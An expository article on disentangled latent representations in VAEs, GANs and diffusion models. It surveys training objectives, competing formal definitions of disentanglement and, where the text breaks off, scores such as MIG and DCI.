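# Disentangled latent spaces in deep generative models, and whether structured latent directions emerge

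## Latent spaces and the case for disentangling them

A deep generative model is a neural network that produces images, sounds or texts resembling its training data. It makes each output from a list of numbers, the latent code, and the set of all possible codes is its latent space. Researchers call a code disentangled when each number controls only one aspect of the output, and entangled when changing one number changes several aspects. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, trace the goal of disentanglement to 1992, when Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network with a penalty on any number in the code that could be predicted from the others. Some researchers still train models to have this property. Others look for it in models that were not trained to have it, usually in a weaker form called a latent direction. This is a line through the latent space, not necessarily a coordinate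 axis, along which one aspect of the output changes.

*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) uses portraits as an example. Suppose the portraits in a collection differ only in the angle of the head, the brightness of the skin and the length of the hair. Each of these is a factor of variation. A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, none of which is the angle of the head. Turning the head or lengthening the hair changes thousands of pixels. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) raises the same difficulty with facial expression, because a person's identity may affect the pixels more than their expression does, even when the task is only to recognise a smile.

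An encoder is a network that compresses a photograph into a code, and a decoder turns a code back into a photograph. Three numbers are enough for these portraits, and in the ideal code they would be the angle *a*, the skin brightness *s* and the hair length *h*. To find out what a trained model's coordinates do, researchers make a latent traversal. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) describe the usual method in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, which is to encode one picture, move a single coordinate from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and decode at every step. With the ideal code, traversing the first coordinate gives a row of pictures in which only the angle of the head changes, whereas with an entangled code the hair might lengthen as the head turns.

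### The variational autoencoder and its descendants

Much of the research on disentangling starts from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013. Its encoder does not assign a photograph *x* a single code. It outputs a probability distribution over codes, normally a Gaussian (bell curve) with a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate:

$$q(z\mid x)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x),\ \mathrm{diag}\,\sigma^2(x)\big)$$

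The word "diag" means that the noise in one coordinate is independent of the noise in every other. To draw a code, the model computes $z_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\varepsilon_j$, where each $\varepsilon_j$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise, and passes the result to the decoder. Writing the draw this way lets the training signal flow back through μ and σ to the encoder. Training then maximises, on average over the photographs,

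$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder assigns a high probability to the original photograph given a noisy code. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed reference distribution, the prior $p(z)$, which is almost always a standard Gaussian in every coordinate. Subtracting the KL term from the reconstruction term gives a lower bound on the log-probability of the photograph under the model, which requires too much computation to calculate directly.

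With Gaussians the KL term has a simple form:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\log\sigma_j^2-1\big)$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and spread 1 for every photograph adds nothing to the KL term, but it carries no information because its value is pure noise. Setting the mean to 1 and the spread to 0.1 for one photograph adds about 2.3 nats (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits). Greater precision therefore increases the KL term, which Burgess and colleagues interpret as an upper limit on how much information about each photograph can pass through the code.

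The β-VAE raises that price. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the KL term by a number β greater than 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The extra weight was meant to force the model to use the most efficient code it could, which they expected to have one coordinate per factor when the factors are independent. They compared traversals on celebA, a large set of celebrity photographs. In the plain VAE, the coordinate that turned the head also changed the person's emotion, gender and glasses, while a model with β = 250 had a coordinate that changed only the angle. Burgess and colleagues give a simpler case, a blurred dot whose only two factors are its horizontal and vertical position. The plain VAE spread these factors over four coordinates, and a small step in the code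 sometimes moved the dot a long way. A β-VAE used two coordinates and moved the dot smoothly. The extra weight also makes reconstructions blurrier, because the code carries less information.

To see where the blur comes from, it helps to split the KL term. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that its average over the training data is a sum of three parts:

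$$I(x;z)\;+\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)\;+\;\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole collection of portraits. The first term is the mutual information between portraits and codes, which measures how much information a code carries about its portrait. The second is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the coordinates are statistically independent across the collection. The third keeps the distribution of each coordinate close to its prior. A β-VAE penalises all three equally, so it also penalises the information that the decoder needs to draw a sharp face.

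Two groups independently decided to press on the middle part alone. FactorVAE, by Kim and Mnih, keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts an additional penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Factor}}=\mathcal{L}-\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

It was meant to buy independent coordinates without paying for them in reconstruction quality. The penalty is hard to compute directly, so they estimate it with a second network. They take a batch of codes and shuffle each coordinate separately across the batch, which destroys any dependence between coordinates. They then train the second network, a discriminator, to tell real codes from shuffled ones. If it can, the coordinates still depend on one another, and its output provides an estimate of how much. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues puts the weight β on the total correlation and leaves the other two parts at weight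 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\beta\text{-TC}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-I(x;z)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)-\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

β-TCVAE was designed to apply the same penalty as FactorVAE without a second network, by estimating the total correlation from each training batch. Averaged over the data, the two objectives are the same when γ = β − 1, so the methods differ only in how they estimate the penalty. Kim and Mnih point out that a low total correlation doesn't by itself make a representation useful, because an encoder that outputs the prior for every photograph has a total correlation of zero but conveys no information about the photograph.

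### GANs and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. It trains two networks against each other: a generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture, and a discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. Nothing in the basic training objective rewards giving hair length its own number. InfoGAN, a 2016 variant, adds such a reward. As Higgins and colleagues describe it, training also maximises the mutual information between a few of the random numbers and the output of a recognition network, so those numbers must have effects that a network can detect in the picture.

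Training a diffusion model means adding noise to examples and teaching a network to predict and subtract it. To generate, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Many diffusion models do this in a latent space to save computation. *DiffRM* (2026), a generator of radio-signal maps, uses a common design in which a pretrained VAE encodes the map, the diffusion model denoises the code, and the VAE's decoder turns the cleaned code into a map. *EchoTrace* (2026), a method for discovering unknown generators of fake faces, uses the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 to convert a 256-pixel square crop into a grid of 4 × 32 × 32 numbers. This grid has 4,096 coordinates laid out like a small picture, compared with three in the portrait example, so anyone who wants a direction for head angle has to look for it across the whole grid or inside the denoising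 network.

### Why a good reconstruction is not enough

A model can reconstruct every portrait perfectly and still have coordinates that mean nothing. Rolínek and colleagues show this by taking the ideal code and rotating it:

$$\begin{aligned} z_1 &= 0.75\,a+0.25\,s+0.61\,h\\ z_2 &= 0.25\,a+0.75\,s-0.61\,h\\ z_3 &= -0.61\,a+0.61\,s+0.50\,h \end{aligned}$$

A rotation loses no information, because a decoder that first turns the code back produces exactly the same portraits as before. But each new coordinate changes several attributes at once, so none can be named after a single attribute. In a traversal of the first new coordinate, raising it by 1 raises the angle by 0.75, the skin brightness by 0.25 and the hair length by 0.61. The second coordinate mostly brightens the skin, but it also shortens the hair and turns the head a little.

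The training objective does not obviously favor a disentangled code. A standard Gaussian prior is unchanged by rotation, so Rolínek and colleagues could prove that rotating the encoder and decoder together changes neither the log-probability of the data nor, for an unrestricted encoder, the lower bound. Requiring the latent variables to be independent does not favor a disentangled code either. If angle, brightness and hair length are independent standard Gaussians, then so are the three mixtures produced by rotating them, and the total correlation is zero for both codes. The diagonal encoder does break the symmetry, because noise that is independent across coordinates generally stops being so after a rotation. This largely accidental feature helps to explain why VAEs learn particular axes.

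The rotated code still has a direction for each factor. For example, moving along (0.75, 0.25, −0.61) turns the head and changes nothing else. But the code is no longer axis-aligned, a stronger property that requires each factor to have its own coordinate. The difference matters little to someone who already knows the direction, but a great deal to someone who hopes to discover the factors by inspecting coordinates one at a time.

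Scientists meet this problem in practice. *OCCAMS* (2026) applies a VAE to spectra of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, and notes that under the plain objective, the coordinates can be mixed and still describe the spectra just as well. It therefore adds outside information through a soft penalty that favours codes in which each coordinate follows at most two of the six parameters of the standard cosmological model.

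### What researchers hoped to gain

The wider case for disentangling comes largely from *Representation Learning*, a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012). They assume that many separate causes produce the data, that these causes tend to change independently, and that any one task depends on only a few of them, though nobody knows in advance which ones. They distinguish disentangling from the common alternative of building invariant features, which ignore whatever a task does not need. If a face recogniser discards head angle, a later system that has to work out where people are looking cannot recover it. They therefore advise keeping as many factors as possible, but separate from one another. Experimenters have since tested many of the predictions that follow from this view.

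The simplest reason to disentangle a latent space is that people could read the model. If the code is disentangled, a person who looks at a few traversals can name each coordinate, and the names should stay correct on new photographs with known angle and hair length. A closely related benefit is controlled editing. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the main attractions as "controllability". When an editor raises the hair coordinate, the hair should grow, and separate measurements of angle, skin brightness and identity should not change.

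Disentangling might also reduce the number of labels needed, which matters because labelled photographs cost much more than unlabelled ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that a subset of the factors behind the pictures will explain most of any label to be predicted, so a code learned without labels should make the labelled task easier to learn. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) goes further and calls disentangling "almost like pre-solving any possible task" relevant to the data, because a learner would only have to pick out the few coordinates that matter. If so, a classifier trained on a hundred labelled portraits should do better with the ideal code than with a rotated version of it. The two codes must contain the same information in different arrangements, because otherwise a better score might only mean that one code contained more.

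Transfer applies the same idea to many tasks. In the 2012 example, one code for faces should serve both a system that recognises people and one that recognises expressions, with each system using its own coordinates. *Deep Learning of Representations* adds that a new observation should require changes only to the parts of the model that deal with the relevant factors. An experimenter can therefore train on one task, or in one setting, and measure how much new data the next one requires.

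Fairness was added to the list later. Wang and colleagues express the general hope that disentangled codes will avoid "confounded or biased semantics". In the portrait example, a company might build a classifier on the code and leave out the coordinate for skin brightness. Its decisions should then stay the same when only the skin brightness of a portrait changes, and one can test this directly by editing portraits.

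The most ambitious claim is that a disentangled model can handle combinations of factors that were absent from its training data, which researchers call compositional generalisation. Bengio and colleagues assume that what a learner finds out about one factor mostly holds across many settings of the others. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a world with small green apples, which can also contain small red apples and big green ones. To test the claim, researchers leave long-haired faces in profile out of the training set, keep other faces that have long hair or are in profile, and then have the model encode or draw the missing combination.

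### Galaxies instead of faces

Astronomers now use these methods on data where the factors are physical quantities. A galaxy's spectrum, its brightness at each wavelength, mixes the effects of its stars, gas and dust, much as pixels mix angle and hair. *Conditional latent factorisation for equation discovery* (Bowles, 2026) starts from codes that a pretrained network assigns to galaxy spectra and derives new codes that suppress redshift, the stretching of light from distant galaxies. A program that searches for short formulas then finds readable equations that predict a galaxy's stellar mass from its redshift and new code. The equations rely on a combination of coordinates that separates old, red galaxies from blue ones that still form stars.

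Van den Bussche, Deger and colleagues (2026), in *pop-cosmos*, come closer to the portrait example. They trained a β-VAE on simulated spectra, each with 4,223 wavelength points, from a galaxy model with 16 physical parameters. The network received the spectra and their overall brightness but not the parameters. Five coordinates were enough. A sixth did not improve the reconstructions, and removing one raised the error by more than two percentage points. Because the galaxies were simulated, the group could compare each coordinate with the true parameters. One coordinate tracked stellar mass, one recent star formation, one dust, and two the state of the ionised gas. Varying the star-formation coordinate smoothly changed the spectrum from that of a galaxy actively forming stars to that of one that has stopped.

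Some parameters have no coordinate of their own. The age of the stars is split mainly between the coordinates for mass and recent star formation. Their metallicity, the share of elements heavier than helium, affects three coordinates, including the one for dust, because dust and heavy elements redden a spectrum in similar ways. The five coordinates are nearly independent of one another, yet the "dust" coordinate responds to two of the simulated physical causes. Whether such a code counts as disentangled depends on how the term is defined.

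## Formal definitions of disentanglement

Under the strictest definition, the five-coordinate galaxy code is entangled. Other definitions are more lenient, and some don't require a list of factors. To compare them, let $v=(v_1,\dots,v_d)$ be the factors that determine a picture. A generating process $g$ turns the factors into a picture $x=g(v)$, and an encoder turns the picture into a code $z$. Together, $g$ and the encoder map factors to codes, and most definitions state which of these maps count as disentangled.

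### Recovering the factors

Under the strictest common definition, every coordinate of the code is a function of one factor, and every factor has a coordinate:

$$z_i=t_i\big(v_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

Here π puts the factors in some order, and each $t_i$ is an invertible function of a single variable. A model can meet this definition even if its third coordinate gives the angle of the head in radians, or if another coordinate measures hair length on a logarithmic scale or runs from long hair to short. Images alone don't determine the order or units of the factors. The rotated portrait code doesn't meet the definition because its coordinates mix factors.

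Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, define identifiability as the requirement that any two models from an allowed class have codes related in this way if they produce the same distribution of images. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a graph to express the same idea, with an arrow from each factor to every coordinate that depends on it. The code is disentangled if each factor has exactly one outgoing arrow and each coordinate has exactly one incoming arrow, however nonlinear the functions $t_i$ are.

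Some factors need more than one number to represent them. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2026) therefore divides the code into blocks and allows any invertible change within a block. For example, a ball's position could occupy a block of two numbers, in any coordinate system. The paper also defines partial disentanglement, in which several factors may share a block but no factor is spread across more than one.

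### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

This definition only separates codes that recover the factors from codes that don't, so it is little help in identifying how a code failed. In 2018 Karl Ridgeway and Michael Mozer split disentanglement into three properties. A code is modular if each part of it depends on at most one factor, compact if each factor affects only one part, and explicit if the code determines every factor.

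Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, test these properties on small counterexamples. For portraits that differ only in angle *a* and hair length *h*, with a code in two parts, the results are:

| Code (first part; second part) | Each part depends on one factor at most | The whole code determines both factors | Each factor can be read from its own part |
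|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: *a*; *h* | yes | yes | yes |
| Constant: 0; 0 | yes | no | no |
| Rotated: 0.8*a* + 0.6*h*; −0.6*a* + 0.8*h* | no | yes | no |
| Duplicated: (*a*, *h*); (*a*, *h*) | no | yes | yes |
| Redundant: (*a*, *a*); *h* | yes | yes | yes |

The constant code is perfectly modular but carries no information about the factors. Zhang and Sugiyama conclude that modularity and explicitness together should define disentanglement, and they prove that a code with both properties also meets the criterion in the last column. If only one part of the code depends on hair length, and the whole code determines hair length, then that part must determine it alone. The redundant code also meets this definition, although a traversal that changes only one copy of *a* reaches codes that correspond to no portrait. To exclude it, they suggest requiring every code to correspond to some combination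 of factors.

Researchers disagree about compactness. Most VAE methods assume one coordinate per factor, but *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos et al., 2018) lists many other methods that let a factor occupy several. Some researchers define explicitness weakly and accept any function that recovers the factors, while others require a linear one.

Defining modularity by prediction causes a problem when factors are correlated. Air is usually colder at high altitude, so a coordinate that equals the altitude also carries information about the temperature. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* that such a coordinate fails Ridgeway and Mozer's own version, which requires zero mutual information with every other factor, even though the coordinate is exactly one factor. The version in the table avoids the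 problem because it concerns dependence, and the coordinate does not change if the temperature changes while the altitude stays the same.

### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu and colleagues define disentanglement by what happens when someone changes part of the code. Let $\hat g$ be the trained generator, $z_I$ the coordinates meant for one factor or group of factors, and $z_{\setminus I}$ all the others. An ideal measuring device $e^*$ reads the true factors off any picture. The coordinates $z_I$ are *consistent* with their factors if holding them fixed and redrawing everything else never changes those factors:

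$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|e^*_I\big(\hat g(z_I,z_{\setminus I})\big)-e^*_I\big(\hat g(z_I,z'_{\setminus I})\big)\big\|^2=0$$

They are *restricted* to their factors if redrawing them never changes anything else:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|e^*_{\setminus I}\big(\hat g(z_I,z_{\setminus I})\big)-e^*_{\setminus I}\big(\hat g(z'_I,z_{\setminus I})\big)\big\|^2=0$$

The coordinates disentangle their factors if both expectations are zero.

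Neither property implies the other. Suppose a portrait code has $z_1=a+h$ and $z_2=h$, so that the decoder draws a head at angle $z_1-z_2$ with hair of length $z_2$. Changing $z_1$ turns the head without changing the hair, so $z_1$ is restricted to the angle. But changing $z_2$ also turns the head, so fixing $z_1$ does not fix the angle. An ordinary latent traversal checks only restrictiveness, so traversing $z_1$ would not reveal this problem. Detecting it requires holding $z_1$ fixed and varying the rest of the code.

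Consistency for every coordinate guarantees both properties, and therefore full disentanglement. For example, if the angle depends only on $z_1$ and the hair only on $z_2$, then changing $z_1$ cannot affect the hair. Shu and colleagues measured both properties in 864 models of simple three-dimensional scenes, each trained to achieve one property for a single factor, and found a strong correlation that their theory did not predict. They attribute it to the models' inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and suspect that the correlation has led researchers to mistake one property for the other.

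These tests still work when factors are correlated, because the redrawn values are sampled from their distribution conditional on the fixed values. But if altitude completely determined temperature, each altitude would allow only one temperature, and a code that mixed the two could pass. A reversed version of the tests applies to encoders. It requires only pairs of images that share a factor, such as pictures of two people wearing the same glasses, without labels for the glasses.

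### Symmetries instead of factors

All of these definitions start from a given list of factors. Higgins and colleagues start from transformations. Their example is an object on a grid that can move right or up and can change hue in steps around a colour wheel. An object that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. Suppose there are 12 columns, 12 rows and 12 hues. The moves form a group, which means that one can combine them and undo them, and this group is a direct product of three smaller ones:

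$$G=G_{\text{column}}\times G_{\text{row}}\times G_{\text{hue}}$$

Each smaller group consists of 12 moves, and the twelfth step returns the object to where it began. Let $w$ be a state of this world and $f(w)$ its code. The code is disentangled with respect to this decomposition if it meets three conditions:

1. Every move $\gamma$ in $G$ also acts on codes.
2. Moving and then encoding gives the same result as encoding and then moving: $f(\gamma\cdot w)=\gamma\cdot f(w)$.
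3. The code splits into three parts, and each smaller group changes only its own part.

The obvious code $(p,q,c)$, which lists the column, row and hue as numbers from 0 to 11, passes. A step to the right adds 1 to $p$, except that 11 becomes 0. That exception means the step is not a linear operation. The stronger, linear version of the definition requires every move to act as a matrix, and Higgins and colleagues satisfy it by placing each number on a circle:

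$$f(p,q,c)=\big(e^{2\pi i p/12},\ e^{2\pi i q/12},\ e^{2\pi i c/12}\big)$$

Each complex number is a point on the unit circle and takes two real coordinates, so the code has six coordinates. A step to the right now rotates the first point by 30 degrees, and twelve steps return it to where it started.

One real coordinate per factor is too few for a linear code. A linear map on a single number multiplies it by a constant $\alpha$, and after 12 steps the number must return to its starting value, so $\alpha^{12}=1$. The only real solutions are 1, which never changes the number, and −1, which makes it alternate between two values, so neither can give 12 columns distinct values. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, used a similar argument to show that two wrap-around positions do not fit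 into a two-dimensional linear code. (Their proof overlooks −1, which also fails because it only separates odd columns from even ones.) They built a working code with four coordinates, but a VAE trained on still pictures and given four coordinates used only two of them. Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, likewise found that most common VAE methods do not learn codes that satisfy the linear definition.

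The symmetry-based definition is looser than recovery in one respect, because it requires each group of transformations to have its own subspace but doesn't require the subspaces to line up with the coordinate axes. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues show that even a constant code satisfies this definition, a flaw it shares with modularity.

In another respect, the symmetry-based definition is stricter than the recovery definition. It requires three-dimensional orientation to stay together in one part of the code, although that part can still be separate from colour. This is because the result of rotations about different axes depends on their order, so the group of all three-dimensional rotations is not a direct product of rotations about three axes. For example, suppose an arrow points upwards, one axis runs to the right and another runs away from the viewer. Turning the arrow by 90 degrees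 about the first axis and then the second leaves it pointing towards the viewer, while the opposite order leaves it pointing to the right. Under the recovery definition, if a programmer renders objects by setting three angles within limited ranges, a code with one coordinate for each angle is disentangled.

The symmetry-based definition also leaves open how to decompose the group. For example, a diagonal move could shift the object one column to the right and advance its hue by one step at the same time. Diagonal moves and pure hue changes generate the same group as before, and the code $(p,\,c-p)$ separates them perfectly, because the diagonal move changes only the first number and the hue change only the second. Higgins and colleagues call such decompositions possible but not natural, and expect an agent to find the natural one by acting in the world. What the moves do cannot be learned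 from still pictures. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues observe that a world in which hue cycles through red, green and blue produces the same collection of pictures as one in which it cycles through red, blue and green.

### A circle on a straight axis

Hue is also hard to represent with one coordinate per factor. Because hue is circular, a straight axis must cut the colour wheel somewhere and place two nearly identical hues at opposite ends. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, trained a β-VAE on shapes that varied in hue and size. When they varied the coordinate most closely tied to hue, the traversal from each starting image stayed within one of two arcs of the colour wheel.

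The researchers compared the β-VAE with their own method, FactoMap, which arranges typical pictures on a lattice that wraps around in one direction. FactoMap's best coordinate removed 89% of the uncertainty about hue, compared with 67% for the β-VAE. For size, the β-VAE did better, with 87% compared with 78%. FactoMap receives the wrap-around shape in advance, so its result is stronger evidence that the right shape helps than that a model can discover it.

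Any definition of disentanglement that requires equal steps in the code to produce equal changes in the picture has a problem when the effect of one factor depends on another. Hue and size can be coupled in this way even when they are statistically independent. Changing an object's hue alters every pixel it covers, so the change in the picture, measured as a Euclidean distance, grows in proportion to the object's width. Changing its size alters only a thin band at the edge, and that effect grows with the square root of the width. When the object becomes four times as wide, a step in hue has four times the effect, but a step in size has only twice the effect. Gupta and colleagues show that rescaling the two factors separately cannot remove the coupling.

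Linear symmetry-based codes avoid cutting the hue circle by giving hue two coordinates. However, in *The Impact of Enforcing Representational Consistency of Identical Transformations for Disentangled Representation*, Jung, Kim and colleagues argue that existing symmetry-based VAEs may still represent the same change, such as a fixed step in hue, differently for different pairs of images.

### Defining factors by their effects on the output

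Another group of definitions looks at what each factor does to the picture. The Jacobian of the generating process is the table of rates at which every pixel changes as each factor changes, with one column per factor. Simon and colleagues require the columns to be orthogonal at every point:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial v_i}\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial v_j}=0\qquad\text{for } i\neq j$$

Two factors may change the same pixels, as long as the products of their effects on each pixel sum to zero across the image. A further condition rules out structure that appears only when several factors vary together.

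Orthogonality alone does not determine the factors. The position of a ball on a field can be written as $(x,y)$, or in polar form as a distance $r$ from some point and an angle θ. With Cartesian coordinates the columns are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are orthogonal. With polar coordinates $x=r\cos\theta$ and $y=r\sin\theta$, so the columns are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r}=(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta),\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}=(-r\sin\theta,\ r\cos\theta)$$

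and their product is again zero. Statistical independence does not always settle the matter either. If the ball's positions form a round Gaussian cloud around the point from which $r$ is measured, then $x$ and $y$ are independent, but so are $r$ and θ.

Simon and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that every combination of factor values must be possible. On a rectangular field, any $x$ can occur with any $y$, but the largest possible distance from the origin depends on the direction, so the condition favours Cartesian over polar coordinates. On the bend of a running track, it favours polar coordinates, because a runner can be in any lane at any point of the bend. Altitude and temperature count as separate factors despite their correlation, because a heated room on a mountain combines high altitude with warm air. The definition excludes a full colour wheel, because each factor must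 run from a lowest to a highest value.

Matthes and colleagues define several kinds of mechanistic independence, none of which depends on how often the factor values occur. In their image examples, each factor is a whole object, including its position, shape and colour.

| Type | Condition | What violates it in images |
|---|---|---|
| D | No pixel responds to two factors | Shadows, reflections, transparency, partial occlusion |
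| M | The sets of affected pixels may overlap, but neither contains the other | An object visible only in its reflection |
| S | The true factors give the Jacobian with the fewest non-zero entries | Heavy overlap; for one-number factors, only when more than half of the affected pixels are shared |
| H₂ | The picture is a sum of separate contributions, one per factor | Usually shadows, reflections and occlusion; transparency unless colours add exactly |

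As an example of Type S, suppose one factor affects pixels 1 to 4 and another affects pixels 4 to 7. The Jacobian then has eight non-zero entries. If a model replaces the first factor with a mixture of both, their effects can cancel only at pixel 4, so that column has at least six non-zero entries, while the other still has four. The total rises from eight to at least ten, so the true factors give the sparser Jacobian.

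Each factor must also be irreducible, meaning it cannot be split into parts that satisfy the same condition. Type D is better suited to separating objects than attributes. For example, head angle and skin brightness both change the pixels of the face, so they cannot count as two factors under Type D.

Matthes and colleagues also consider orthogonal columns, which they call "Type O", and say that orthogonality leaves the factors underdetermined without further assumptions about their distribution. Simon and colleagues say that their own definition does not rely on statistical independence. The two positions are compatible, because requiring that all combinations occur is also an assumption about the distribution, though a much weaker one than independence.

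### Decodable, linear and axis-aligned

A factor is *decodable* from a code if some function of the code recovers it. This is a weak property, since even a photograph used as its own code would satisfy it. The photograph contains all the information that any encoder could extract from it.

A factor can have a *linear direction* in two senses. A reading direction is a list of weights whose weighted sum of coordinates gives the factor. An editing direction is a line along which the factor changes while the others stay fixed. In the code $z_1=a+h$, $z_2=h$, the angle $a$ equals $z_1-z_2$, so its reading direction is $(1,-1)$, but its editing direction is $(1,0)$. Adding $(1,-1)$ to the code increases the angle by 2 and also reduces the hair length $h$ by 1. The two directions coincide in the rotated portrait code because a rotation preserves right angles, but they need not coincide in a trained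 model.

A factor is *axis-aligned* if it has its own coordinate, as the recovery definition requires. That coordinate is automatically an editing direction, but it may not be a linear reading direction. For example, if $z_1=a^3$, moving $z_1$ changes only the angle $a$, but reading the angle from $z_1$ requires a cube root.

A code can satisfy some of these claims without satisfying the others. In the rotated portrait code, every factor has a linear direction but none has its own axis. When two numbers place hue on a circle, hue is decodable, but it is not a weighted sum of the two numbers, and no fixed direction advances it everywhere because the direction of travel changes around the circle. A ball's horizontal position is decodable from its polar coordinates as $r\cos\theta$, but it also has no fixed direction in those coordinates. A linear classifier that predicts hair length well from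 a model's codes provides a reading direction. Only editing a code along that direction can show whether doing so lengthens the hair and changes nothing else.

### Whether true factors exist

The recovery definition assumes that there is a correct set of factors to recover. Simon and colleagues argue that learning factors without labels only makes sense if such a set exists and doesn't depend on human judgement. Their two conditions are meant to identify it. The examples of the field and the running track support these conditions to some extent, since the choice between Cartesian and polar coordinates follows from where the ball or the runner can go. Higgins and colleagues also believe that the structure of the world determines a natural decomposition. They suggest, for example, that gravity gives an agent a reason to separate vertical movement from horizontal movement.

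One objection to formal definitions of disentanglement is that there are many of them. Matthes and colleagues say that mechanistic independence, unlike statistical independence, has no universal form, and the types they define can divide the same scene differently. Orthogonality also depends on how the output is recorded. Suppose two factors change a pair of sensor readings by $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are orthogonal. Doubling the first sensor's sensitivity turns these changes into $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, whose dot product is 3, so they are no longer orthogonal even though the scene is the same. Whether a code counts as disentangled also depends on its purpose. A code that keeps a ball's two position coordinates in one block is disentangled if the goal is only to separate position from colour, but not if the goal is to separate the coordinates from each other.

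Both answers can hold for the same data. People choose the sensors, the collection of examples and the criterion, and the factors may then follow without any further human decision. In the galaxy spectra, dust and metallicity are separate parameters because the astronomers' simulator treats them separately. Their effects on a spectrum are similar rather than orthogonal, so they would not count as two factors of the spectrum under Simon and colleagues' definition. An astronomer who wants to know how much of a galaxy consists of heavy elements will still want to separate the two.

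## How disentanglement is measured

A trained network almost never meets any of these definitions exactly, so researchers score how close it comes. Before they had scores, they judged latent traversals by eye. Kim and Mnih object that this is subjective and too slow for comparing algorithms, because someone has to look at traversals from many starting pictures and many training runs. Most scores require data with known factors, usually pictures from a graphics program, and compare those factors with the model's codes.

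### Four common scores

The FactorVAE score, which Kim and Mnih proposed along with their model, is a test of consistency. If a coordinate represents size, it should stay still whenever size does. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a factor, fix it at a random value, and generate a batch of pictures in which all the other factors vary.
2. Encode the pictures and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over the whole data set.
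3. Record which coordinate varies least within the batch.
4. Repeat for many batches. For each coordinate, find the fixed factor that most often accompanied it in step 3, and use that factor as the coordinate's prediction.
5. Draw new batches and count how often the prediction is right.

*Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) used 800 batches of 200 pictures to set the predictions and another 800 batches to test them. Randomly guessing among *K* factors gives a score of 1/*K*, so *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of metrics, mentions rescaling the score.

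Kim and Mnih designed this score to replace the β-VAE score of Higgins and colleagues. The older score takes pairs of pictures that share one factor, averages the absolute differences between their codes, and measures how accurately a linear classifier identifies the shared factor from that average. Kim and Mnih found a model that scored 100% even though it ignored the orientation of the shapes. The classifier could identify orientation by elimination, because only pairs that shared an orientation differed in all the coordinates the model used.

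Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor $v_k$, it takes the coordinate with the most information about that factor, $z_{j_k}$, and subtracts the information in the runner-up. Dividing by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$, its total uncertainty, puts the gap on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{j_k};v_k)-\max_{j\neq j_k}I(z_j;v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

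Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three separate scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, or DCI. They train one regressor per factor to predict it from the code, then read off how heavily each regressor relies on each coordinate. This gives a table $R$, in which $R_{ij}$ is the importance of coordinate $i$ for predicting factor $j$. Dividing each row by its sum gives $P_{ij}$, and dividing each column by its sum gives $\tilde P_{ij}$. With $K$ factors and $L$ coordinates, the scores are

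$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij},\qquad C_j=1+\sum_{i=1}^{L}\tilde P_{ij}\log_L \tilde P_{ij}$$

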